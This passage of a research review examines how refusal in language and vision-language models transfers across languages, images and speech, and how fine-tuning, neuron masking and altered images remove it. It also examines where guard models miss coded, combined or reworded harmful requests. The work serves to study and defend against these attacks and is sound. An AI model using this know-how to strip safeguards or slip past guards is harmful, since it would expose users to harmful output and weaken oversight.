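| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | Image | 23.6% | 12.4% | 5.7% | 23.0% | 5.5% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | Text | 16.2% | 9.0% | 2.9% | 18.6% | 3.0% |
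| Qwen3-VL-8B | Image | 30.7% | 19.3% | 10.0% | 35.2% | 13.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Text | 19.6% | 12.4% | 6.9% | 21.3% | 8.5% |

Training the shared neurons reduced compliance more than training random neurons or all the weights did. A few results in unseen languages were weaker than average. With harmful images, Qwen still complied with 20.6% of requests in Finnish, and Llama's compliance rate in Norwegian rose from 9.5% to 11.1%.

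Training random neurons still achieved between 49% and 63% of the reduction, so English safety data help in other languages even when the trained neurons have no special connection to safety. Training the shared neurons is more effective, but the choice of neurons doesn't explain all of the transfer.

The results provide less evidence about transfer between modalities. Each English training example included an image as well as text, and the paper describes no test in which the researchers trained on one kind of harm and measured the other. The training also had almost no room to improve Qwen's responses to a separate set of harmful requests in Bengali, because Qwen had complied with only 0.32% of them beforehand. Shi and colleagues nevertheless cite the 0% compliance rate after training as evidence of transfer to a low-resource language.

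Some of Gemma's improvement may come from greater caution in general. It refused 20 of 218 harmless questions about images, up from 4, while Qwen refused 14, down from 15.

#### Does the choice of neurons matter?

The April study trained safety neurons on data in all ten languages, and the choice of neurons mattered much less there. Qwen's compliance fell to 6.19% for harmful images and 5.47% for harmful text after training safety neurons, and to 7.66% and 7.34% after training random neurons. Shi and colleagues nevertheless call the safety neurons irreplaceable targets. The choice may matter more when the training data cover only one language, though the two studies also used different training settings.

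The same study also tested neurons found with harmful text on image requests, and neurons found with harmful images on text requests, so the neurons weren't chosen for being shared. Training the text neurons reduced harmful answers to image requests by 45% on average, and training the image neurons reduced harmful answers to text requests by 60%. But training random neurons in Qwen had reduced harmful answers by 75% for image requests and 62% for text requests. Unless the transfer tests used much less training data, these reductions are weak evidence that the neurons themselves are special.

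Yu and colleagues found a clearer difference. Training the neurons shared by text, images and audio cut Qwen2.5-Omni's average compliance from 29.1% to 4.6%, while training random neurons cut it only to 21.0%. The training included no video, yet compliance with requests combining text and video fell from 33.4% to 6.2%. On a separate video benchmark, it fell from 30.6% to 16.6%. Video is largely a series of images, so generalizing from images to video is a smaller step than generalizing from text to speech.

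#### English-only training in text models

English data worked less reliably in the text models. When Zhang and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B's English safety neurons on English data alone, its average compliance on AdvBench-x rose from 7.8% to 42.9%. When Miao and colleagues trained the same model's English pathways, its compliance fell from 3.8% to 1.2%. Their method did not work as well on Qwen3-8B, which still complied with 23.4% of MultiJail requests after English-only training.

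In both studies, adding translated examples reduced Gemma's compliance on AdvBench-x to below 0.4% and Qwen3-8B's on MultiJail to about 8% or 9%. The translations need not include the target language. When Zhang and colleagues left Bengali out of the training data, Llama's compliance in Bengali still fell from 66% to 13% on one test set and from 73% to 15% on the other.

### What masking leaves open

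Masking neurons chosen for their importance in two languages will probably affect both. A model with mostly separate mechanisms could still have some neurons that matter in both, so a rise in compliance in both languages doesn't show that refusal as a whole is shared. *NeuroStrike (2025)* avoids this problem by using only text requests to choose neurons, and disabling them also substantially increased harmful answers to image inputs in vision-language models.

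Independent replication would also help, because all five studies that select shared neurons or pathways, or measure their overlap, have Fei Shen and Tat-Seng Chua as authors.

Even with the shared neurons masked, Qwen3-VL-8B gave no harmful answer to about half of the harmful requests. Other neurons may have caused some refusals, or the model may have given harmless answers without refusing, as Qwen3-VL often did in Malik and colleagues' tests. The compliance rates don't distinguish between these possibilities, and they don't show whether masking stopped the model from recognizing harm or only from acting on it.

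The choice of judge affects the rates as well. *One Anchor for All* counts an answer as compliant unless its main judge classifies it as safe. For the trained Qwen model, the compliance rates were 10.0% for harmful images and 6.9% for harmful text with this judge, but 1.7% and 1.3% with a second judge. The masked model's rates might also be much lower with the second judge.

Masking identifies neurons that the original model relies on, but fine-tuning may remove refusal by changing other neurons. Similarly, harmful training in Poppi and colleagues' freezing experiment worked by changing other weights. None of the five studies fine-tuned a model on harmful data, so they don't show whether the shared neurons change when a model loses its refusals through such training.

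## Does safety training carry over as removal does?

If languages and modalities share a refusal step, strengthening it with English text should improve safety across all of them, just as disabling it reduces safety across all of them. Two studies from 2024 reported that safety training did transfer widely. Later studies found more gaps, partly because the researchers trained the models to do different things.

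### Two early successes

In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) trained six language models on 24,576 pairs of English passages to prefer a harmless continuation to a toxic one. They then had the models continue toxic openings in 17 languages, generating 25 continuations per opening. For the 1.3-billion-parameter mGPT, the probability that at least one of the 25 was toxic fell from 46.8% to 3.9%.

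The four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters improved less, and their probabilities after training were still between 14.5% and 23.2%. Li and colleagues think this is because they trained less than 2% of the weights in these models but all the weights in the smaller ones. In mGPT, toxicity fell least in Hindi, Korean and Czech. English training reduced toxicity more in languages whose sentences the model could better match to their English translations, which suggests that transfer depends on how similarly a model represents each language and English.

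The researchers also found neurons that, in several languages, respond to toxic prompts and make toxic words more likely. Training on English reduced these neurons' activations, which would explain why toxicity also fell in the other languages.

However, the models were continuing a text, not deciding whether to refuse a request, so they could become less toxic without judging what a user wanted. Li and colleagues point out that earlier studies had found little transfer between languages when models learned to refuse harmful instructions.

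The second result concerned images. Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, used unlearning, which here means training a model away from harmful answers. They minimized a loss with three parts, where a, b and c are weights:

loss = −a × (loss on harmful answers) + b × (loss on refusals) + c × (change in answers to harmless requests)

The minus sign makes harmful answers less likely, the second part teaches the model to refuse instead, and the third keeps its other answers close to the original model's. The researchers trained only the backbone of two vision-language models, LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-1.6, and used only text.

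LLaVA-1.5's harmful-compliance rate fell from 75.7% to 7.5% on one set of attacks that combine images with text, and from 37.5% to 1.8% on another. The model answered ordinary questions about images as accurately as before, so it had not simply stopped responding to images.

Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that unlearning with images as well as text has no added benefit and takes about six times as long. Their comparison is not quite a fair test of training on images, because the multimodal unlearning used only FigStep, a small set of images that show harmful requests as written words. That unlearning left compliance at 28.5% on the first set of attacks. When they instead fine-tuned the model to refuse a more varied collection of image attacks, compliance fell to 7.9%, almost as low as with text unlearning. They acknowledge that the range of harms in the training data matters more than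 the modality.

### Unlearning in both directions

In *One Modality to Forget Them All* (July 2026), Balaji, Ren and colleagues applied the same kind of unlearning in both directions. They trained the backbones of three vision-language models on harmful text and tested them with FigStep images, or trained them on image attacks and tested them with typed requests. The models connect images to the backbone differently. LLaVA-1.5 uses a small projector, InstructBLIP compresses each image into 32 vectors, and IDEFICS has extra layers throughout the backbone that draw on the image.

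The table shows how often the answers contained none of 28 standard refusal phrases, before and after unlearning:

| Model | Trained on text, tested with images | Trained on images, tested with text |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 85.6% → 0.9% | 73.6% → 40.3% |
| InstructBLIP | 96.6% → 4.4% | 95.2% → 3.1% |
| IDEFICS | 92.6% → 0.0% | 100.0% → 31.9% |

Text unlearning carried over to images in all three models, but image unlearning carried over fully to text only in InstructBLIP. The guard model Llama Guard, used as a second measure, gave the same ranking of the models. After image unlearning, it rated 13.9% of LLaVA's answers to typed requests unsafe, 9.7% of IDEFICS's and 2.8% of InstructBLIP's.

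Neither measure is reliable. The phrase list counts answers such as a repeated "I don't know" as compliance. Llama Guard errs in the other direction and missed 74% of the post-unlearning answers that human annotators judged unsafe. It also rated only 0.3% of IDEFICS's answers to the FigStep images unsafe before any unlearning, so by that measure there was almost no unsafe behavior to remove.

Balaji and colleagues attribute the differences to how tightly each design ties images to text. They say LLaVA's simple projector lets the backbone process the two separately, whereas InstructBLIP's 32 vectors force them together. But they repeated the image unlearning in another experiment, using the same data and again training only the backbone. The second results for LLaVA and InstructBLIP were close to the first ones (44.4% and 2.8%), while the figure for IDEFICS was 4.2% instead of 31.9%. Because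 two runs of IDEFICS differed by 28 points, single runs of the three models are weak evidence about architecture.

The two directions are also hard to compare because their tests use different requests. The FigStep images contain harmful requests in writing. The typed test has 72 requests. Some are framed as fiction or coursework, and a few are about mining or demolition and worded so that a model might reasonably answer them. The image attacks used for training also came with text, so the training was not purely visual. A fairer test would use the same requests in both directions.

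*Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models* (2025) found the opposite asymmetry for facts, which carry over better when a model learns them from images and is tested in text than the other way around. The study also found that models struggle to unlearn a fact in a modality other than the one in which they learned it. Refusing and forgetting may transfer differently, but it is too early to conclude that transfer from text to images is generally easier than the reverse.

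#### Altered images

Balaji and colleagues then gave the text-unlearned models 90 new images of harmful written requests in 11 styles, including role-play, foreign languages and simple codes. Between 57.7% and 69.2% of the answers contained no refusal phrase. Llama Guard rated 16.3% to 39.4% of the answers unsafe, compared with at most 0.4% on the FigStep images.

The researchers conclude that changing how the text looks can recover most of the unlearned behavior. This goes further than the evidence, because they give no rates for these images before unlearning, and many images change the request's wording as well as its appearance. Typing the same 90 requests would have shown whether the images or the disguised wording got past the training. The results do show that the protection was much narrower than the FigStep test suggested.

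The paper's proposed remedy, CrossInf, estimates which parts of the backbone most affect behavior in the other modality and trains only those. The estimate requires a few examples in that modality, but CrossInf doesn't train on them. After image unlearning with CrossInf, Llama Guard classified 1.4% of LLaVA's answers to typed requests as unsafe, and none of the other two models' answers. The share of LLaVA's answers without a refusal phrase rose slightly, to 43.1%, so the method seems to work more by making answers harmless than by making the model refuse.

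On the altered images, Llama Guard found no unsafe answers after CrossInf. The paper also reports large drops in answers without a refusal phrase, but those figures use the setting that scored best for each model on this same test. With the settings used elsewhere in the paper, 63.5% of InstructBLIP's answers lack a refusal phrase, compared with 57.7% after ordinary unlearning.

### Why text safeguards may miss pictures

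Text unlearning carried over to images, but vision-language models often fail to apply the text safeguards they inherit from their language models to pictures. In *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models*, Xu, Pang and colleagues (2025) showed three models 20,531 pictures of things such as guns, blood and insulting gestures, and asked them to describe the harmful content. They also gave the models captions of the same pictures. Qwen-VL-Chat refused 87% of the captions about guns but 6% of the pictures. No model refused more than 6% of the pictures in any category.

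Some of these refusals would be undesirable, since the categories include alcohol and cigarettes. The gap between captions and pictures is still informative, because their content is roughly the same.

Xu and colleagues attribute the gap to a mismatch inside the backbone. They found the layers where words like "sorry" gain the most probability when a model refuses a text prompt. Blocking attention to the harmful words in these layers reduced refusals more than blocking it in other layers. In the same layers, the activations for a picture and its caption were much less alike than their shared meaning would suggest. The layers that trigger refusal may therefore not respond to a picture of a gun as they would to the word.

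The researchers added the average activation of a picture's caption to the activations of the picture. The models then refused more pictures, especially when the caption's activation was added in the layers that trigger refusal. This fits the explanation, but the addition also gives the models the caption's content, so they may be responding to the text rather than processing the picture better.

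A stronger test is their remedy, which changes how a model learns to see. In addition to the usual training on images, it applies this penalty at each layer, where cos is cosine similarity:

penalty = −cos(image, caption) + log(1 + e^(cos(related text, caption) − cos(image, caption)))

The first part rewards the model for representing an image the way it represents the caption. The second part grows when a related text retrieved from a large collection is closer to the caption than the image is. None of this training teaches the model to refuse images.

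The resulting model refused 9% to 31% of the pictures, depending on the category, while LLaVA-1.6, which has the same backbone, refused 2% or less. The model's refusal rates were 53% to 77% of the backbone's rates for the captions. Its performance on general vision tasks did not suffer. Some of the refusals may come from the retrieved text, which accompanies each picture during testing too and sometimes comes from a set of harmful passages. But the model did better than LLaVA-1.5 even without that text, so better-matched activations probably account for some of the improvement.

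Xu and colleagues also report that their method works better than text unlearning, but they actually compared it with multimodal unlearning on FigStep, which Chakraborty and colleagues had found to be much weaker. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether their method works better than unlearning from text alone.

The two lines of work tested different inputs and safeguards, which makes their results easier to reconcile. FigStep images contain written words, which the backbone may represent much as it does typed text, while a picture of a gun contains none. Unlearning also makes harmful answers less likely whatever the input, as Chakraborty and colleagues emphasize, whereas inherited refusal depends more on the model recognizing the request as harmful.

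### Extending English safeguards to other languages

Newer multilingual methods use a model's own behavior in English as the standard for other languages. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, measured how strongly a model prefers a safe answer to an unsafe one:

gap = (log-probability of safe answer / its length) − (log-probability of unsafe answer / its length)

In Llama-3.1-8B the gap was 1.58 in English but only 0.04 in Bengali. On the same 100 requests, the model complied with 9% in English and 55% in Bengali. Zhao and colleagues trained the model to bring the gap in six other languages closer to the English one, while keeping its English activations nearly unchanged. Average compliance on MultiJail, a set of harmful requests in several languages, fell from 31.9% to 6.0%. Compliance in Bengali and Swahili also fell a great deal but remained the highest, at 12.4% and 10.8%.

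All the tested languages were in the training data, so this is not evidence of transfer to new ones. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests for such transfer by training models on requests in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, then testing them in six other languages. The method uses two copies of the same model, a teacher and a student. The teacher receives each request in both English and another language, and is instructed to reason in English before answering in the other language. The student receives the request only in the other language and is trained to match the teacher's probabilities for each token, so no one has to write model answers.

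These are the compliance rates on MultiJail in the six languages absent from training, for a version in which the student learns from the teacher's answers:

| Language | Llama-3-8B, before | After | Qwen3-8B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 22.5% | 2.9% | 14.0% | 1.6% |
| Vietnamese | 13.7% | 1.3% | 10.5% | 2.2% |
| Korean | 17.5% | 1.9% | 13.3% | 2.9% |
| Thai | 10.8% | 2.2% | 9.5% | 2.9% |
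| Javanese | 39.4% | 11.1% | 19.7% | 17.5% |
| Swahili | 69.5% | 6.0% | 94.9% | 63.8% |

Safety training appears to carry over less well to Swahili and Javanese in Qwen3, but not in Llama. Qwen3's 63.8% compliance rate in Swahili is misleading because it includes answers the judge marked invalid. These account for 57.1 points, and unsafe answers for only 6.7. Qin and colleagues found that the model reasoned safely in English and then failed to produce a usable answer in Swahili, so the problem is mostly a lack of ability, as with PALO in Bengali and Urdu. Javanese is a more genuine exception on MultiJail, but on a second set of requests Qwen3's compliance in Javanese fell from 18.0% to 3.6%.

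The effects of DPO, a more standard method of safety training, also carried over to most of the new languages. After Qin and colleagues used it to train Llama to prefer safe answers in the same four languages, compliance with harmful requests fell below 7% in five of the six new languages but was still 53.3% in Swahili. Self-distillation did much better in Swahili, also without Swahili data, so missing data alone doesn't explain the DPO result. Training only the shared neurons, using English data, had also helped in other languages.

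### Safety training on one kind of harm

To test transfer across harm categories, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, started with a version of Mistral-7B that had learned to be helpful but had not learned to refuse. It gave unsafe answers to more than 90% of harmful requests. From it they fine-tuned broad and narrow models, each on 500 ordinary examples and 500 safety examples. The safety examples covered many kinds of harm for the broad models but only one for each narrow model, either harassment or illegal acts.

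A larger language model had written the safe answers by criticizing and revising harmful ones according to a set of ethical principles. The researchers used four such sets, based on consequences, duties, virtues and deference to humans, and trained one broad model and two narrow ones for each set.

All eight narrow models became much safer on a general test and on kinds of harm that the researchers had filtered out of the training data. The worst of them gave harmful answers about 56 percentage points less often than the original model, but still did so for more than a third of requests. The narrow models were also less safe than the corresponding broad ones.

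The held-out categories are better evidence than the general test, which includes harassment and illegal acts themselves, as well as other categories that may overlap with the training examples. The researchers filtered the harassment dataset to remove examples that overlapped with weapons, and the illegal-acts dataset to remove examples that overlapped with misinformation. Part of the improvement could also come from the models becoming more cautious in general, though the 500 ordinary examples should have discouraged them from refusing everything.

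Virtue-based training produced the safest model when the training data was broad, but among models trained only on harassment, consequence-based training did best on the general test. The principles that work best with broad data may therefore not be the ones that generalize best from a single harm category.

Removal seems to spread more evenly than safety training does. Kabir and Tiganj needed only eight requests from one category to produce nearly uniform compliance across 16 categories. However, their models had already learned to refuse, and a reward for harmful answers could undo that. Del Pinal and colleagues had to teach refusal to a model that had almost none, which may be harder for reasons unrelated to how refusal spreads.

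### Does removal spread more easily?

Part of the apparent difference arises because researchers judge the two by different standards. After Poppi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-2 on harmful English data, compliance in Bengali rose by 34% of the possible increase, which counts as successful removal. Image unlearning in LLaVA reduced unsafe answers to typed requests by 62%, according to Llama Guard, which counts as incomplete transfer. The standards differ because an attacker can manage with a model that complies half the time, while a developer can't accept one that complies one time in seven.

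A fair comparison needs both changes in the same model. The experiments with refusal directions offer one, since Wang and colleagues and Ivanova both ablated the English direction and steered with it. The table expresses each effect as a share of the largest change possible:

| Model | Tested in | Rise in compliance after ablation | Fall in compliance after steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | Yoruba | 0.7 | 0.5 |
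| Qwen2.5-14B | Belarusian | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Bashkir | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Tajik | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Safety and removal carried over equally well in Belarusian, where the unmodified model refused most harmful requests. Removal carried over better than safety in the three languages with weak safeguards. The comparison isn't exact, because ablation removes the whole component while the effect of steering depends on its strength.

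Zhao and colleagues provide another, unintended comparison. When they used Bengali's weak preference for safe answers as the standard instead of English's strong one, Llama-3.1's compliance rose from 31.9% to 58.2% on average, and from 14.6% to 35.6% in English. The average rise was 39% of the possible increase, whereas training towards the English standard had achieved 81% of the possible decrease. Here safety carried over more than its loss did, but both versions trained on all the languages, and garbled answers count as compliance, which may inflate the Bengali result.

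The mixed account offers one explanation of why removal carries over more widely than safety training. Disabling a shared refusal step works for every input, but strengthening it helps only where the model recognizes the harm. The results for languages with weak safeguards fit this explanation, as does the remedy of Xu and colleagues, which increased refusal of pictures by making the backbone represent them more like text. If the explanation is right, safety training should also spread widely when it acts on the answer rather than the request, which is roughly what happened with toxic continuations and text unlearning.

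The image unlearning in LLaVA fits this explanation less well. Typed requests should be the easiest for the model to recognize, so a refusal step strengthened with images should have worked on them too, but the model still did not refuse 40% of them. The ambiguous requests in that test may partly explain this, but the model may also have learned to refuse inputs that looked like the attacks in its training data.

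This suggests another possible reason for the asymmetry. Safety training has to teach a model to refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, and a model can learn to do this from cues that exist only in the training data. Removal teaches it to answer everything, so the model doesn't have to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

Training a model to refuse every English request, including harmless ones, would help to separate the two explanations. If blanket refusal spread to Swahili and to images as readily as blanket compliance does, the difficulty would lie in telling harmful requests from harmless ones rather than in adding refusal. One vision-language model refused nearly all images, safe or not, when steered with directions derived from text, which suggests that blanket refusal may spread this way.

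A model that fails to refuse may already be able to recognize harm. In the self-distillation experiment, Llama-3-8B's compliance in Swahili fell from 69.5% to 6.0%, although the training included no Swahili. Its average scores on multilingual tests of knowledge and mathematics hardly changed, so a general loss of ability is an unlikely cause. The model must have understood a good deal of Swahili beforehand, and it probably lacked a reliable link from that understanding to refusal.

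## What the transfer results mean for defence

Standard tests of refusal use harmful requests typed in English. But languages and modalities seem to share the step that produces a refusal but not the recognition of harm that triggers it. Fine-tuning can therefore affect refusals unevenly, so a model that passes the English test afterwards may still comply with harmful requests in another language or modality.

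### Testing a model after fine-tuning

The table gives harmful-compliance rates for one case each involving another language, images and speech:

| Model | Training data | Typed English requests | Other requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | Harmless Portuguese text | 30.2% → 36.8% | Portuguese text: 17.7% → 42.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Images with text | 1.9% after training | Same requests with a photograph: 61.5% after training |
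| Kimi-Audio | Harmless English speech | Not measured | English speech: 4.6% → 87.1% |

The first row comes from the gentler training that Hawkins and colleagues tried. If a company accepted fine-tuned models whose compliance had risen by no more than ten points, Gemma-3-1B would pass in English, with a rise of 6.6 points, and fail in Portuguese, with a rise of 24.8. Testing this model only in English would therefore miss the problem after the gentler training but catch it after the stronger training, which raised English compliance by 41.8 points. Gemma-3-4B is a worse case, because its English compliance mostly fell while its Portuguese compliance quadrupled.

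The second row uses Liu and colleagues' figures, which don't include an image rate from before training. But a company that tested only typed requests would have considered LLaVA safe.

The speech row is incomplete because Roh and colleagues tested only spoken requests. Typed requests might also have revealed the damage they found, although they write that text-based evaluations cannot detect it.

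Ten languages, four modalities and sixteen kinds of harm make 640 combinations, too many to test after every round of fine-tuning. The results suggest testing the language and modality of the training data first, because Hawkins and colleagues usually found the larger relative change there. Next come the other kinds of input that users will send, even if the training data contained none of them. For example, training on transcripts alone weakened Qwen2.5-Omni's refusal of spoken requests. After those, the most informative tests are in languages with weaker safeguards where the original model still refused most requests, which leaves room to measure a drop in refusals.

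The amount of training text in a language is a poor guide to where safeguards are weak, so it is safer to run the chosen tests on the original model first. Zhang and colleagues found that 22 of their 61 model configurations were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages. They also found that the requests most affected by language tended to concern physical harms, such as theft and weapons, so a short test should include some of these.

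Testing a model on only one set of harmful requests can also understate how often it complies with others. After training on a random quarter of the recordings, Qwen2.5-Omni complied with 5.2% of spoken AdvBench requests but 19.3% of those from SafetyBench, a set of 939 requests that covers misinformation and discrimination as well as more obvious crimes.

Automatic judges need checking in weaker languages. *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026) compared two guard models with human annotators on 50 answers per language. One guard agreed with the annotators on all 50 answers in Korean but only 35 in Swahili, and the other agreed on 44 in Korean and 32 in Swahili. The annotators read Korean translations, so some of the disagreement in Swahili may come from translation. Hawkins and colleagues had a similar problem translating answers back into English for their judge.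 At least 91% of the translations were accurate in six languages, but only 74% were in Irish and Tagalog.

### Protecting a model during fine-tuning

Roh and colleagues tested two ways to limit the damage from harmless fine-tuning. One is to choose training data unlike harmful requests. They turned each recording, or its transcript, into a vector and compared it with the vectors for a set of harmful requests:

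distance = 1 − (cosine similarity to the most similar harmful request)

A recording whose closest harmful request has a similarity of 0.985 gets a distance of 0.015. They then trained on the recordings with the largest distances, judged either by meaning or by sound. These are the rates of compliance with spoken AdvBench requests:

| Model | Before training | Farthest in | A quarter | Half | Three-quarters |
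|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 7.69% | Meaning | 3.27% | 3.27% | 2.31% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 7.69% | Sound | 5.96% | 1.73% | 1.35% |
| Kimi-Audio | 4.62% | Meaning | 3.27% | 0.19% | 0.77% |
| Kimi-Audio | 4.62% | Sound | 2.12% | 21.54% | 8.18% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.19% | Meaning | 5.19% | 9.62% | 1.73% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.19% | Sound | 10.77% | 6.54% | 1.73% |

The method worked well for Audio Flamingo 3, whose compliance fell in every setting on both AdvBench and SafetyBench, whereas training on randomly chosen recordings had raised it. The results for Kimi-Audio were mixed. Qwen2.5-Omni's compliance rose in every setting on AdvBench, and in several settings on SafetyBench it rose from 3.4% to about 20%.

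The paper reports one improvement for Qwen2.5-Omni, a SafetyBench rate of 1.73%, but this is probably a copying mistake. The same figure appears for AdvBench, where it corresponds to 9 of 520 requests, but no whole number of SafetyBench's 939 requests gives 1.73%.

Roh and colleagues suggest that any fine-tuning can easily raise Qwen2.5-Omni's very low starting compliance rate. Their other results count against this, because fine-tuning on two other sets of harmless speech left its compliance with AdvBench requests below 2%. Distance in sound also can't explain why Audio Flamingo 3 became safer after training on the recordings that sounded least like harmful requests, because training on those that sounded most like them lowered its compliance too, to about 3%.

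The kind of training data may matter more. Training Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni on examples with written-out reasoning raised compliance with AdvBench requests by less than one point and lowered compliance with SafetyBench requests. The researchers think the models start to comply and then correct themselves while reasoning. But the examples also came from a different dataset, so something other than the reasoning may have protected the models.

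#### A written instruction

The other defence leaves the damaged weights alone and adds a written instruction to refuse harmful requests. Roh and colleagues tried it on one damaged version of each model:

| Model | AdvBench, without | AdvBench, with | SafetyBench, without | SafetyBench, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 65.58% | 0.00% | 17.78% | 0.43% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 24.42% | 0.00% | 21.41% | 5.86% |
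| Qwen2.5-Omni | 30.09% | 0.58% | 24.92% | 5.92% |

The instruction is text and the requests were speech, so a repair in one modality worked in another. It did not fully restore Qwen2.5-Omni, which had complied with only 3.41% of SafetyBench requests before fine-tuning. The paper describes the versions it tested as those with the highest compliance, but its tables include a version of each model that complied more often. It also reports no test of harmless requests with the instruction in place, which matters because a model that refused everything would also score zero.

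Safety instructions may do much less after a model has been trained on harmful answers. In Kabir and Tiganj's experiment, telling Qwen2.5-7B to think about safety barely helped after such training.

Both defences also work only if whoever controls the model applies them. A company that offers fine-tuning as a service can screen the data and add the instruction to every conversation. Someone who has downloaded the weights can skip the screening and delete the instruction. Freezing the weights behind refusal doesn't solve this either, since harmful training changed other weights instead.

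### Guards outside the model

If many kinds of refusal depend on one step, a second safeguard is more useful when it doesn't depend on that step. A guard model has its own weights, so fine-tuning the main model doesn't change it.

How much protection the guard adds depends on whether it fails on the same requests as the model. Suppose the model complies with 5% of harmful requests and the guard misses 14%. If their failures are unrelated, 0.05 × 0.14, or 0.7%, get past both. If the guard misses every request that the model answers, 5% do. Once fine-tuning has removed most of the model's refusals, the share that gets through depends mainly on the guard's miss rate. At 80% compliance, for example, 11% get through if the failures are unrelated, and at most 14% if they overlap.

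#### Modalities

*Omni-UBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured this for seven general models asked to act as guards and eight dedicated guards. All 15 systems take text, images and audio, and most also take video. The benchmark has about 184,000 inputs from 37 sources, and 22% of the inputs are harmless. The table gives each system's recall, which is the share of harmful inputs it flags, and the share of inputs it still flagged after the researchers replaced the image with a blank one.

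| System | Text | Audio | Image | Video | Blank images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniGuard-7B | 86% | 95% | 93% | 26% | 0% |
| GuardReasoner-Omni-7B | 87% | 99% | 97% | 8% | 0% |
| MultiGuard | 96% | 97% | 99% | 98% | 79% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 88% | 95% | 91% | 13% | 19% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B, trained as a guard | 96% | 99% | 97% | 46% | 49% |
| Average of all systems tested | 86% | 90% | 89% | 42% | 26% |

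Guards work about as well on speech and images as on text, which is encouraging given how unevenly models refuse across these modalities. They do worse on video alone, with an average recall of 42%. MultiGuard and a small Qwen model inflate that average, since each also flagged at least half of blank videos. Without those two, it falls to 31%. Average recall is 76% when text accompanies the video, so the weakness may lie in recognising harmful content from video frames alone.

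Training a model as a guard can make it flag inputs for the wrong reasons. MiniCPM-o-4.5 flagged no silent recordings before this training and 96% afterwards. Its recall on harmful requests rose, but a company using it with speech would have good reason to distrust its flags.

The guards did worst when harm was hidden. Average recall was 39% when a harmless picture and a harmless question were dangerous only in combination, 41% for coded text and 43% for coded text inside images. Vision-language models also struggle with harm that emerges only from a picture and a question together, so a guard and the model it protects may well miss some of the same requests. This is more likely when the guard is built from the model it protects. OmniGuard and GuardReasoner-Omni are both fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Omni, so if a company used either to protect Qwen2.5-Omni, the guard and the model would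 share the same underlying training on images and audio. Wang, Chen and colleagues did not compare the guards' misses with those of the models they would protect, so the extent of the overlap is still unknown.

#### A guard that reads the model's activations

Alibaba's *PGuard* (2026) is by design less independent of the model it protects, because it estimates risk from that model's activations as the model processes a request and writes its answer. This adds less than 2.3% to the running time of a large model. On the multilingual image-and-text requests of Lingua-SafetyBench, its best version reached an F1 score of 0.788, against 0.509 for Meta's separate guard, Llama Guard 4. F1 combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.

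PGuard assumes that the model's weights stay fixed. A guard like this could still work after fine-tuning if, as Roh and colleagues argue, fine-tuning removes refusal but leaves the model's recognition of harm intact. It may fail if fine-tuning also changes how the model represents harm. Testing PGuard before and after harmful fine-tuning would show whether the guard still works, and would also be a good test of whether recognition survives.

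The developers also propose sending whatever PGuard flags to a separate guard for a second check. This reduces false alarms, but the separate guard never receives the requests that PGuard misses. To provide independent protection, both guards would have to screen every request.

#### Languages

The evidence on guards across languages is less consistent. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) reports scores that show no clear advantage for English. Qwen3Guard-8B, in its more lenient setting, scored 89.4 in English, 91.1 in Arabic and 82.7 in Chinese, while Llama Guard 4 scored 62.7 in English and between 60.9 and 72.1 in other languages. *Exstill* (2026), a chip developer's paper that also promotes its own guards, found that Llama Guard 4 lost roughly 30 points on requests in languages other than English. The measured gap between languages may therefore depend as much on the choice of test as on the guard.

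Guards perform worse in languages with less training text. In tests on African languages, *UbuntuGuard* (2026) found that guards from every model family scored highest in English. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) attributes such gaps to a lack of training in telling safe from unsafe content in other languages, rather than to an inability to reason in them. If so, guards have much the same problem as the models they protect, and more multilingual training should help both. *CREST* (2025) tries to cover 100 languages by training a guard on only 13 well-resourced ones, chosen to represent groups of similar languages.

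A guard can also score well while relying on particular words. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested five moderation systems, including two multilingual guards, on messages in eleven languages. Their test pairs harmful messages with harmless ones that look similar, such as an insult and a friendly use of the same slur. In 51 of 55 system-language combinations, the system separated the two less well than native speakers did. Results in Arabic were near chance even for the more capable systems, although Arabic was Qwen3Guard's best language in the other test. The messages were between people, not requests to a model, but a guard that reacts to vocabulary would have trouble with both.

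In *BabelSafe*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness in 13 language settings, most of them well resourced. They wrote harmful requests that broke regional rules on AI, then reworded them as professional or bureaucratic enquiries. PolyGuard's recall fell from 67% to 21% and Qwen3Guard-8B's from 44% to 4%. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard did much better, falling from 94% to 72%, but the researchers gave it the rule that applied to each request. The other guards may have missed some requests because their definitions of harm didn't cover them. That explains the low starting rates better than it explains the drop, since the reworded requests broke the same rules.

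### Models that anyone can download

Users of open-weight models can remove a guard as easily as they can remove a written instruction. Only the safeguards in the weights remain, so developers have tried to train refusals that survive tampering.

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open text models against nine kinds of tampering. For each pair of model and method, they tried 40 configurations and kept the most harmful result in which the model retained at least 90% of its score on a knowledge test. They rated each answer from 0 to 1 for how far it complied and how specific and convincing it was. Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one method. Harmful fine-tuning on multilingual data averaged 0.76, close to the 0.82 for ordinary harmful fine-tuning of all the weights.

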